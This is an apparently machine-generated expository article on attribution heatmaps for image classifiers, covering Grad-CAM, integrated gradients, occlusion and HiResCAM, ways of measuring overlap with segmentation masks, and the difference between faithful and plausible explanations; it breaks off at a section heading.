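# Faithfulness of attribution methods and feedback from segmentation masks

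## Heatmaps, segmentation masks and the feedback they give

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its contribution to a model's output. For images, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap laid over the image, with warm colours marking high scores. Papers also call this a saliency map, an attribution map or an attention map. A segmentation mask marks which pixels of the image belong to an object, or to a region that somebody has judged relevant. Researchers compare heatmaps with masks to judge models and attribution methods, and to retrain models that rely on the wrong parts of an image.

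If a classifier labels a photograph "boat" and the heatmap lies on the boat, someone might conclude that the classifier recognises boats. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) applies this reasoning to a deep neural network and a Fisher vector model, an older design that averages statistics of small local patterns over the image. The two models had similar average precision on the boats of PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of labelled photographs, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher vector model. But the network's heatmaps lay mostly on the boats, while the Fisher vector model's lay mostly on the water below them. Bach and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector model recognises the context rather than the object, and would probably do far worse on boats out of the water.

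Four years later, some of the same researchers tried a picture of a shipwreck on land. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Fisher vector model labelled the wreck "aeroplane", while the network's heatmap for "boat" still had positive values along the wreck's outline. One picture is thin evidence, but it is a new kind of evidence about the Fisher vector model, because the model gave a wrong label when there was no water. The only evidence in the network's favour here is another heatmap.

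The conclusion "it recognises boats" is warranted only if two conditions hold. First, heat on the hull must mean that the model used the hull, which depends on the heatmap's faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what the model used. Second, the model's use of those pixels must mean that it responds to boats, rather than to something else in the same place, such as a flag or a painted number.

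### What the classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from an image to a list of numbers, one for each class. The image is also represented as numbers, which for a colour photograph are a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel. Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which process the image in layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a network in which each convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU. Some layers then keep only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

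A feature map is the grid of responses from one filter. The first layer of this network turns a 224 by 224 image into 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells, and the last convolutional layer ends in 256 maps of 6 by 6. Feature maps keep rough positions, so a high value in the upper left of a map comes from the upper left of the image. Early maps respond to edges and colours, and late maps respond to things like dogs or keyboards. Zeiler and Fergus also found a late map that responded to the grass in the background of pictures whose foreground objects had little in common.

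The final layers combine the feature maps into a class score for each class, also called a logit. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

A heatmap for a class's probability can differ from a heatmap for its score, because the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. Suppose a picture scores 4 for "boat", 2 for "aeroplane" and 0 for "horse". Softmax gives "boat" a probability of 0.87. If the aeroplane score drops to 0, the boat's probability rises to 0.96, although the evidence for a boat has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, chose the score for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used it for their heatmaps.

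The gradient measures, for each input number, how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly and all the others stayed fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all of these rates in a single backward pass through the network.

### Four attribution methods

The simplest heatmap is the gradient itself. Write $x$ for the image and $x_{ij}$ for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. The input gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues gives that pixel the value

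$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij}} \right|$$

and, for a colour image, takes the largest of the three colour values. A pixel is hot if a small change to it would move the score a lot. The justification is that very close to the image $x$ the network behaves almost like a linear function, and in a linear function the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters.

Grad-CAM works on feature maps instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of a convolutional layer, normally the last, and weight each by its average gradient:

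$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a map. A place is hot if the feature maps that raise the class score are active there. The outer ReLU sets negative values to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues take them to belong mostly to other classes. The resulting heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks they used, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

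Integrated gradients start from a different worry, namely that a gradient can be zero at a pixel that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. This function climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so an input gradient would give $x$ no credit for an output that it wholly determines. Their remedy is to pick a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture, and to add up the gradients on the straight line from the baseline to the image:

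$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

A pixel is hot if it raised the score as the image faded in from black. In the example with baseline 0, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. The values always add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

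Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. As a formula, with $x_{\setminus R}$ for the image with region $R$ in grey:

$$O_c(R) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus R})$$

In an occlusion heatmap, a region is hot if covering it lowers the score. Zeiler and Fergus measured the probability instead of the score. In one of their photographs, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and when a ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

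The methods differ considerably in how much computation they need. Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, and occlusion takes one forward pass for every position of the square. Their heatmaps also differ. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how similarly Grad-CAM and occlusion rank the parts of an image, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average over 2,510 PASCAL images was 0.254. The older methods they tried scored lower, and they took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is more faithful, but 0.254 is still low for two heatmaps of the same decision.

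This is partly because each method defines a contribution differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, such as what to compare the image with or what to substitute for a missing feature. Bach and colleagues made their boat heatmaps with another method, layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels, under a rule meant to keep the total constant.

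### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the model will be used. The Fisher vector model used one for horses. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007 carry a copyright tag near the bottom edge, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was assembled. On a picture with the tag in the bottom left corner, the heatmap for "horse" was hottest there. When Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's decision hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher vector model labelled the car a horse.

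The heatmap raised the suspicion that the model used the tags, and the edits confirmed it by showing reliance, the dependence of a model's output on a region or feature. Test accuracy did not reveal this because the test pictures carried the same tags. The Fisher vector model's average precision for horses was 80.5%, close to the network's 81.6%. Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but in fact read the faces of the people who asked them (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

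Whether the water under the boats is also a shortcut depends on where the model will be used. A model that relies on the water to recognise boats may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs, but it would be close to useless with a harbour camera, because every picture would have water in it.

### Where masks come from

Many masks come with a dataset. MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, has outlines for objects in 80 categories. PASCAL VOC has bounding boxes, and researchers often use the inside of a box as a rough mask. In medicine, people with clinical training usually draw the outlines, since a layperson cannot tell where a tumour ends. Software now does much of the tracing. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) say that good masks have become easy to obtain partly because of SAM 3, a model from Meta that segments whatever a prompt names. They consider masks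 trustworthy because people have typically checked them, but found regions derived from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to be only coarse guides.

Bounding boxes take less work to draw than segmentation masks. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, trained models with boxes instead of masks and found that guidance could work with boxes on as little as 1% of the training images. However, boxes also include background. Bach and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane at take-off, a thin diagonal object whose box is largely sky.

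Even a perfect segmentation mask shows only where something is in the image. The annotator draws it without looking at the model, and has to decide what counts as relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using images from a search engine, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. After the researchers balanced the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Comparing the first network's heatmaps with masks of the whole person would not have revealed the problem, since faces and hair lie inside those masks.

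### Three ways to measure overlap

Overlap is the agreement between a heatmap and a mask, and papers measure it in several ways that can give conflicting results. In this example, a picture of four by four cells shows a boat in the middle and water along the bottom. The numbers are heatmap values, and the bold cells are the boat's mask.

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | **9** | **2** | 0 |
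| 0 | **3** | **1** | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area shared by two regions divided by the area they cover together. To get a region from a heatmap, someone has to choose a threshold and count the cells above it as hot. Selvaraju and colleagues used 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes from heatmaps. On this grid, that makes seven cells hot, three of them in the mask. Together the hot cells and the mask cover eight cells, so IoU is 3/8, or 0.38. With a threshold of 40% it falls to 1/7, or 0.14, and with 50% it rises to 1/4, or 0.25. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold on held-out images, which at least prevents anyone from picking the one that gives the best score afterwards.

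The pointing game uses only the hottest cell of the heatmap. If that cell lies on the object, it is a hit, otherwise a miss, and the score is the share of hits over many images. The grid is a hit because the 9 is on the boat. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the game, also reported that ignoring the model and always pointing at the centre of the image scores 69.5% on PASCAL VOC 2007. One of the attribution methods it tested scored 68.1% on one network, and the best result was 85.1%. On COCO, where objects are smaller and scenes more crowded, pointing at the centre scores only 27.7%. So a hit on a photograph with one large object in the middle is very weak evidence for an attribution method.

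In-mask share is the fraction of a heatmap's total positive value that lies inside the mask. With $A^+$ for the positive heatmap values and $M$ for the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere:

$$\text{in-mask share} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} A^+_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^+_{ij}}$$

The boat holds 15 of the 30 units of heat, so the share is 0.5. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would get 0.25, because the mask covers a quarter of the picture. This measure needs no threshold and counts every cell. Wang, Wang and colleagues introduced it as the energy-based pointing game in *Score-CAM* (2019). The survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) says it is frequently used in recent comparisons of attribution methods.

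The same heatmap gets a full score in the pointing game, 0.5 for in-mask share, and between 0.14 and 0.38 for IoU. Even within one metric, the score can depend on which cells are averaged. Bach and colleagues divided the average heat outside the box by the average heat inside it. As written, their formula averages over all cells and gives 0.33 for this grid, which suggests that the model concentrates on the boat. Lapuschkin and colleagues restate the ratio using only cells with positive values, which gives exactly 1.

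### What people do with the result

Mask feedback is any judgement or training signal obtained by comparing a heatmap with a mask. Using it to judge a model means assuming that the heatmap is correct and counting heat outside the mask as a fault of the classifier. Bach and colleagues judged models this way when they computed their ratio for all 20 PASCAL classes. They concluded that the Fisher vector model generally relies more on context than the network does, with boats and aeroplanes among the worst cases.

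Judging an attribution method by how well its heatmaps match segmentation masks means assuming that the classifier relies on the object, and treating heat elsewhere as the method's error. Zhang and colleagues ranked methods this way, as did Wang and colleagues.

Feedback from a segmentation mask can be used as a training signal to change the model so that its heatmap fits the mask better. This is usually done with a heatmap penalty, a term added to the training loss that penalizes heatmap values outside the mask. A person can also provide the correction during training. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that show a user the heatmap and accept an improved one in return.

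In-mask share has served all of these purposes. It began as a score for attribution methods, and Rao and colleagues later used it both to evaluate models and as the quantity to maximise in training. The first two uses rest on opposite assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a way to test integrated gradients. They considered the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box, but noted that context can legitimately contribute to a prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the heat fell on the leaf. They found no empirical test that could separate a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Similarly, the 15 units of heat in the bottom row of the grid may come from a classifier that relies on water, or from an attribution method that puts heat on water the classifier does not use,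 and every overlap measure gives the same value in both cases.

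## What it means for a heatmap to be faithful to a model

Telling these two cases apart requires a standard that does not depend on where the boat is, and faithfulness is that standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally well to heatmaps of images.

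An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that learns to write justifications by imitating human ones. Its justifications will sound human however the model reached its prediction. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

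They draw two rules from the definition. Tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of how good an explanation is, because people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The tests also should not use gold labels, which are correct answers supplied by people, because these reflect what the model should do. A segmentation mask is a gold label, so by these rules overlap with a mask measures plausibility, however carefully someone drew it. *Do Explanations Explain?* (Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) makes the same objection for images, that nothing guarantees a model uses the features a person would.

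A useful explanation may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the explanations look better when the answers are correct, but the highlighted words would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. An image version would put heat on the object when the classifier is right and on the background when it is wrong, so overlap with segmentation masks would perfectly predict whether the classifier is correct.

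Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies what the model does, so it loses information and will always be wrong on some input. Researchers had mostly looked for such counterexamples and then declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. The claim that Grad-CAM is faithful is too vague to be useful, but a researcher could check whether it is faithful enough on a particular network's chest X-rays to show when the network relies on the hospital's label. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

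### Overlap, stability and completeness

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) describes a picture of a cat and a litter box. If the heatmap covers one half of the cat while the model uses the other half, all the heat is inside the cat's mask and the in-mask share is 1, but none of the heat is on the part the model uses. The horse pictures are the opposite case, because the heat was on the copyright tags, which the model did use but which lie outside any horse mask.

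Lobet and Chiaromonte nevertheless count agreement with a hand-drawn segmentation, which they call meaningfulness, as one of four parts of faithfulness. By that definition, if a model recognises cats by their litter boxes, an accurate heatmap gets a lower score because of the model's mistake. This brings back the confusion Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to remove.

A heatmap is stable if it changes little when the image changes little. A heatmap that is identical for every image is perfectly stable but gives no information about the model. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found a less extreme case in SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the image. They measured fidelity by how well the heat on a set of pixels predicts the drop in score when those pixels are removed. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in their comparison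 but had the lowest fidelity, while integrated gradients had low stability and higher fidelity.

Sometimes the instability comes from the model. When Kiourti and colleagues added slight random noise to a picture, the classifier mislabelled about half of the noisy copies, although they looked much like the original. If the decision changes, a faithful heatmap should probably change too, so Kiourti and colleagues compare heatmaps only between images that look alike and get similar scores.

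Completeness is easy to fake because it concerns only the sum of a heatmap's values. Haddad, Barkan and colleagues point out in *Soft Local Completeness* that anyone can rescale a heatmap until its sum is right. In their example, a classifier's output for "great grey owl" is 0.8 higher on a photograph of the owl than on a black image. If the photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, giving each pixel a value of about 0.000016 satisfies completeness without showing where the owl is. They also note that several well-regarded methods are not complete.

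Two complete methods can also give different attributions for the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, where the output is 1, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Integrated gradients give all of the output to $x_1$, the input that limits the result. Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, give half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

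### Three things "used" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "used". "The model used the water" can mean that the water contributed to the score, with its pixels pushing the result up. It can also mean that the model relied on the water, so changing the water would change the output. Or it can mean that the model will fail on other pictures, where boats appear without water.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide a score into contributions. Occlusion measures how much the model relies on a region, at least when that region is covered in grey. A heatmap of a single picture cannot establish how the model will do on other pictures, where the light, angle and background differ. The wreck that the Fisher vector model labelled "aeroplane" was evidence of how that model does on other pictures.

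*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) treats necessity and sufficiency as the building blocks of every successful explanation. A region is necessary if the output changes without it, and sufficient if it produces the output on its own. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. After the researchers removed an object from a picture, the models often still answered confidently that it was there. In those cases, the rest of the scene was sufficient for the answer and the object was not necessary, contrary to what a person would expect.

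### Two cues that each suffice

Suppose a classifier's score is $\max(a, b)$, where $a$ is the strength of the object's features and $b$ is the strength of a watermark. In one photograph both are 1, so the score is 1. Removing either cue leaves the score at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. An occlusion heatmap made by covering one cue at a time is therefore blank, although each value correctly measures the effect of covering that cue alone. The heatmap also violates completeness, because its values add up to 0 while removing both cues changes the score by 1.

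A cue's Shapley value is the average amount it raises the score when the cues are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Whichever of the object and the watermark is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has a Shapley value of one half.

Someone with a mask of the object would draw different conclusions from these results. The blank occlusion heatmap gives an in-mask share of 0 divided by 0, so there is nothing to compare, and a careless reader might conclude that the model uses neither cue. Removing both shows that the two together matter, but not how the model would do with only one of them. The Shapley heatmap gives an in-mask share of 0.5, which looks like a model that half depends on the watermark. But several quite different models have that heatmap:

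| | $\max(a,b)$ | $(a+b)/2$ | $\min(a,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with both cues | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (object, watermark) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Score with the watermark removed | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Score with the object's features removed | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The model that takes the maximum recognises the object in photographs without a watermark, but it also gives a full score to a watermark with no object. The model that takes the minimum never mistakes a lone watermark for the object, but it misses every object without a watermark. A mask cannot distinguish the two models because their heatmaps are the same. Scoring each cue alone does distinguish them, and so would testing on photographs that contain only one of the cues.

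Real networks can behave like the maximum. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. The gradient is also zero, so an input gradient heatmap would be blank too. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, so it can assign importance to inputs even where the gradient is zero.

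Researchers disagree about whether redundant cues should get credit. Khakzar and colleagues consider equal credit desirable, and they test attribution methods for it by generating pairs of image patches that are each sufficient for an output. *MinShap* (2026) treats equal credit as a problem for feature selection, because a feature can have a positive Shapley value when it adds nothing to the others. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) raises the same objection to sharing credit between two AI models, using a game with exactly the values of $\max(a,b)$. Equal credit seems right for describing what each cue contributes but wrong for identifying which cues the model could do without. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. That is true when the purpose of the attribution is unspecified, but the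 question "would the score fall if this watermark were gone?" has a definite answer.

The example also shows that a heatmap can be unstable for a good reason. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.99$. With a baseline of 0 for both cues, integrated gradients give the object all the credit, because its cue is larger at every step from the baseline. With $a = 0.99$ and $b = 1$, all the credit goes to the watermark. The image has hardly changed and the score is still 1, but in-mask share has dropped from 1 to 0. Comparing only images with similar scores, as Kiourti and colleagues do, would not prevent this. The heatmap correctly shows which cue set the maximum, but it would badly mislead someone who wants to know what the model can do without.

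### Faithful methods and faithful models

Papers also differ in what they mean by faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg take the model as given and ask how well an explanation matches it. Hundal and colleagues define "attention faithfulness" as the degree to which a model's attention influences its decision. They compute every heatmap with Grad-CAM, delete or restore pixels in order of heat, and compare models trained in different ways, so a better result describes a trained model together with its heatmap. They measure overlap separately, using IoU, and call it attention alignment.

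Taken literally, the definition has a problem because Grad-CAM computes its heatmap after the network has produced its score, so the heatmap cannot influence the decision. Deleting pixels can only show whether the highlighted pixels influence the decision.

Even on that reading, a higher faithfulness score need not mean a more accurate heatmap. Suppose a picture is cut into 100 patches. One classifier averages equal amounts of evidence from all the patches, another uses only one patch, and each has a perfectly accurate heatmap. Deleting the ten hottest patches lowers the first classifier's score by a tenth and the second's to 0. The second classifier's heatmap therefore gets a far higher faithfulness score, even though neither heatmap contains an error.

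The difference matters most when researchers use Grad-CAM to find a fault, retrain the model with masks, and then report that faithfulness improved. The retrained model may rely on a compact region that Grad-CAM shows well. This would not show that Grad-CAM was right about the original model, whose heatmaps were the reason for retraining. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a trained model as more faithful. It rewards a vision-language model when its heatmaps overlap with boxes drawn by people, and reports that the model's reasoning became more faithful. A higher reward would not be enough to establish this, since the reward measures agreement with people.

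A network can be built so that its heatmap takes part in the decision. The networks of Lobet and Chiaromonte compute a coefficient for each pixel, multiply it by the pixel's value and add up the products to get the score. The coefficients therefore account exactly for the final sum. But the network computes them from the whole picture, so a high coefficient on the cat may depend on the litter box next to it. Removing the litter box could then change the score even if all the heat lies on the cat. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise this and test for sensitivity to context separately. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs to be tested.

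### Right about where, silent about what

Suppose the heat lies exactly on a stop sign, and covering the sign makes the classifier fail. The heatmap correctly shows where the evidence is, but a coarse heatmap could look the same whether the model uses the sign's octagonal shape, its red colour or the word on it. Similarly, if a classifier recognises cats by the texture of their fur, its heatmaps would do well on every comparison with a cat mask, but it might label a fur coat "cat".

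Such a heatmap accurately shows which region the model uses, so it would be odd to call it unfaithful. The mistake is to conclude from it that the model recognises shapes. But because the heatmap shows only location, mask feedback is limited in what it can correct, as with the faces and hairstyles in the doctor and nurse pictures. Finding out what the model uses inside the outline requires changing one property and keeping the others the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) suggests doing this when a model names a stop sign's octagonal shape as its evidence, by changing the shape, leaving the rest of the scene alone, and asking the model again.

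### When the model draws the box

Users can also ask a vision-language model which part of an image it used, and it may reply with a box. The box resembles a thresholded heatmap, and its IoU with a mask can be computed in the same way. But an attribution method computes a heatmap from the network's activity or from its responses to altered images, whereas the model generates the box as part of its answer, and the box may not match the part of the image it used.

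A model might draw an excellent box around the relevant region and still answer from the rest of the scene, so comparing the box with the correct region does not establish whether the box is faithful to the model. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) asked several models for the region needed to answer a question about a picture. With the coarsest version of the picture, the boxes covered the centre of the correct region for between 19% and 62% of the questions, depending on the model. These percentages measure how well the models can find the relevant region.

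Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, came closer to testing whether models use the image regions they select. They studied DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, which choose a box, zoom in on it and continue reasoning with the enlarged crop. When they replaced the crop with one from a different part of the picture that barely overlapped with the original box, accuracy hardly changed, whereas inserting mistakes into the written reasoning changed it a lot. They conclude that the models largely ignore the crops.

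This is good evidence that the models did not need the crop. However, they still had the full picture, so the two may be redundant cues, like the object and the watermark, and the crop could have contributed when it was correct. Gains on some answers can also cancel losses on others in the average accuracy. I would not conclude that the crops never matter, but the result is enough to show that a displayed box is not reliable evidence of what produced the answer.

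To test a model's explanations, Ding and colleagues prompt it for an answer and an explanation, alter something the explanation mentions, check that the edit stayed mostly within the intended region, and repeat the question. The answer does not always have to change. If a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can still answer "car" after the headlights are removed, but its explanation should stop citing them. In one example, a model's explanation cited a racket's strings, and still cited them after the researchers had replaced the strings with a solid surface.

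Six models responded consistently, in both answer and explanation, to between 44% and 60% of the edits. The figures depend somewhat on which language model grades the responses. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about 0.60 with one grader and 0.54 with another. A failure can also mean that the model misread the edited picture. Ding and colleagues also caution that passing shows only that these particular edits revealed no inconsistency.

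In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld whole inputs instead of editing regions. They asked ten vision-language models what answer each of two inputs would have supported alone, and then supplied the inputs one at a time. When the models identified film genres from a plot summary and a poster, their statements implied that in 14.3% of cases neither input alone would have given the same answer, but the true figure was 38%. On a set of network-flow problems, each presented both as text and as a picture with the same information, the models' statements implied that in 88.3% of cases either version alone would have given the same answer, but this held in only 54.6%. So two cues can be redundant in the data without being redundant for the model, and asking the model is a poor way to find out. Javadov and colleagues draw conclusions only about the models'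 behaviour, not about the computation inside them. A box drawn by a model could be tested the same way, by asking the model what it would answer with the box covered and with everything else covered, and then giving it each version of the image.

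## How a heatmap comes to highlight places the model does not use

A heatmap is more closely tied to the model's computation than a box the model draws, but it can still highlight places the model does not use. The cause is often a single step in the attribution method's formula.

### Averaging over positions

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by one number, the average of its gradients. A network may use a feature map in one part of the image and ignore it in another, and the average loses this information.

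Suppose a network has one feature map of two by two cells, and an object fills the left column. The value in each cell, called its activation, is 4 on the left and 1 on the right. The final layer multiplies each activation by a weight, 0 on the left and 4 on the right, and adds the products.

| | Each left cell (object) | Each right cell |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution to the score | 0 | 4 |
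| Average weight | 2 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM value | 8 | 2 |

The score is 8, and all of it comes from the right cells. In a weighted sum, the gradient at each cell is its weight, so the average gradient is 2. Grad-CAM therefore gives 8 to each left cell and 2 to each right cell. The in-mask share is 16/20, or 80%, although the object contributes nothing to the score. Blanking the object sets the left activations to 0 and leaves the score at 8.

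Averaging can also hide places the model does use. If the left weights were −4 instead of 0, the average would be 0 and the heatmap would be blank, even though the object would lower the score by 32.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

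$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the example this gives 0 on the left and 4 on the right, which is what each cell contributes. The proof that this always works covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every cell of every feature map, so the class score is

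$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

where $b_c$ is a constant. The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^k_{ij}$, so $H^c_{ij}$ is exactly the amount that position $(i,j)$ adds to the score, and the values over all positions add up to $S_c - b_c$.

In many modern networks, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet use global average pooling, which averages each feature map into a single number before the final layer. Every cell of a map then has the same gradient, $w^k/Z$, so Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients changes nothing. To compare the methods on PASCAL VOC, Draelos and Carin had to use versions of ResNet and DenseNet without this pooling. The error in the four-cell example therefore cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, but it can occur in VGG16, an older, still common network that ends in three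 fully connected layers. HiResCAM is not guaranteed to be faithful in VGG16 either, because the gradient at a cell depends on which units in the later layers are active.

Grad-CAM's error can also make a model look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest CT scans in which a network predicted lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. Someone comparing the Grad-CAM heatmaps with a lung mask would have blamed the network for Grad-CAM's error. The scans are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

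### The pixels behind a cell

HiResCAM's guarantee concerns the cells of the last convolutional layer. Each cell depends on an area of the image called its receptive field, which is much larger than the cell's place in the heatmap. Software makes the heatmap by stretching the grid of cells over the image, as if each cell depended only on the pixels beneath it. The receptive field grows with each convolutional layer. A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. A filter of the same size in the second layer covers 3 by 3 cells of the first, which together depend on 5 by 5 pixels. Pooling layers make the receptive field grow faster because they double the distance between neighbouring cells. By the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a cell's receptive field is 196 by 196 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, but its place in the heatmap is only about 16 by 16.

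Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They took a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps have 14 rows, and fixed at 0 all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows to the next layer. This hides only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, because the lowest feature-map row still connected depends on pixels as far down as row 170. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs reasonably well, with an accuracy of 66.5%, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights fixed.

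They then tested it on 200 pictures with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the hidden strip at the bottom. Half were composites of two photographs, and half came from an image generator. Grad-CAM put heat on the hidden animal. The strip accounted for about 22% of the heatmap's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values), which is not the same as 22% of the total heat. Grad-CAM did much better than a uniform heatmap, which would score 49%, but the correct score was 0. Six related methods scored between 18% and 56%. If a heatmap for a network like this one highlighted a copyright tag at the bottom edge, it would wrongly suggest that the network used the tag.

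Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace the problem to the average gradient, which Grad-CAM applies to every row, including the disconnected ones. They also study a simple untrained network that cannot use the lower half of its feature maps, and prove that if it has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image isn't black.

HiResCAM scored exactly 0 because the gradient in the disconnected rows is 0. Its heatmap correctly shows which cells feed the next layer, but not which pixels matter. The stretched heatmap was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the network. An object in the band between would get an in-mask share of 0 however much the network relied on it.

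The four-cell example avoided this problem by assuming that the right cells respond only to the right side of the picture. If their receptive fields also covered the object, blanking the object could change their activations and therefore the score, and HiResCAM's heat on the right would be misleading. Standard ResNets also have this problem, because global average pooling does not shrink receptive fields.

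### Heatmaps that copy the image

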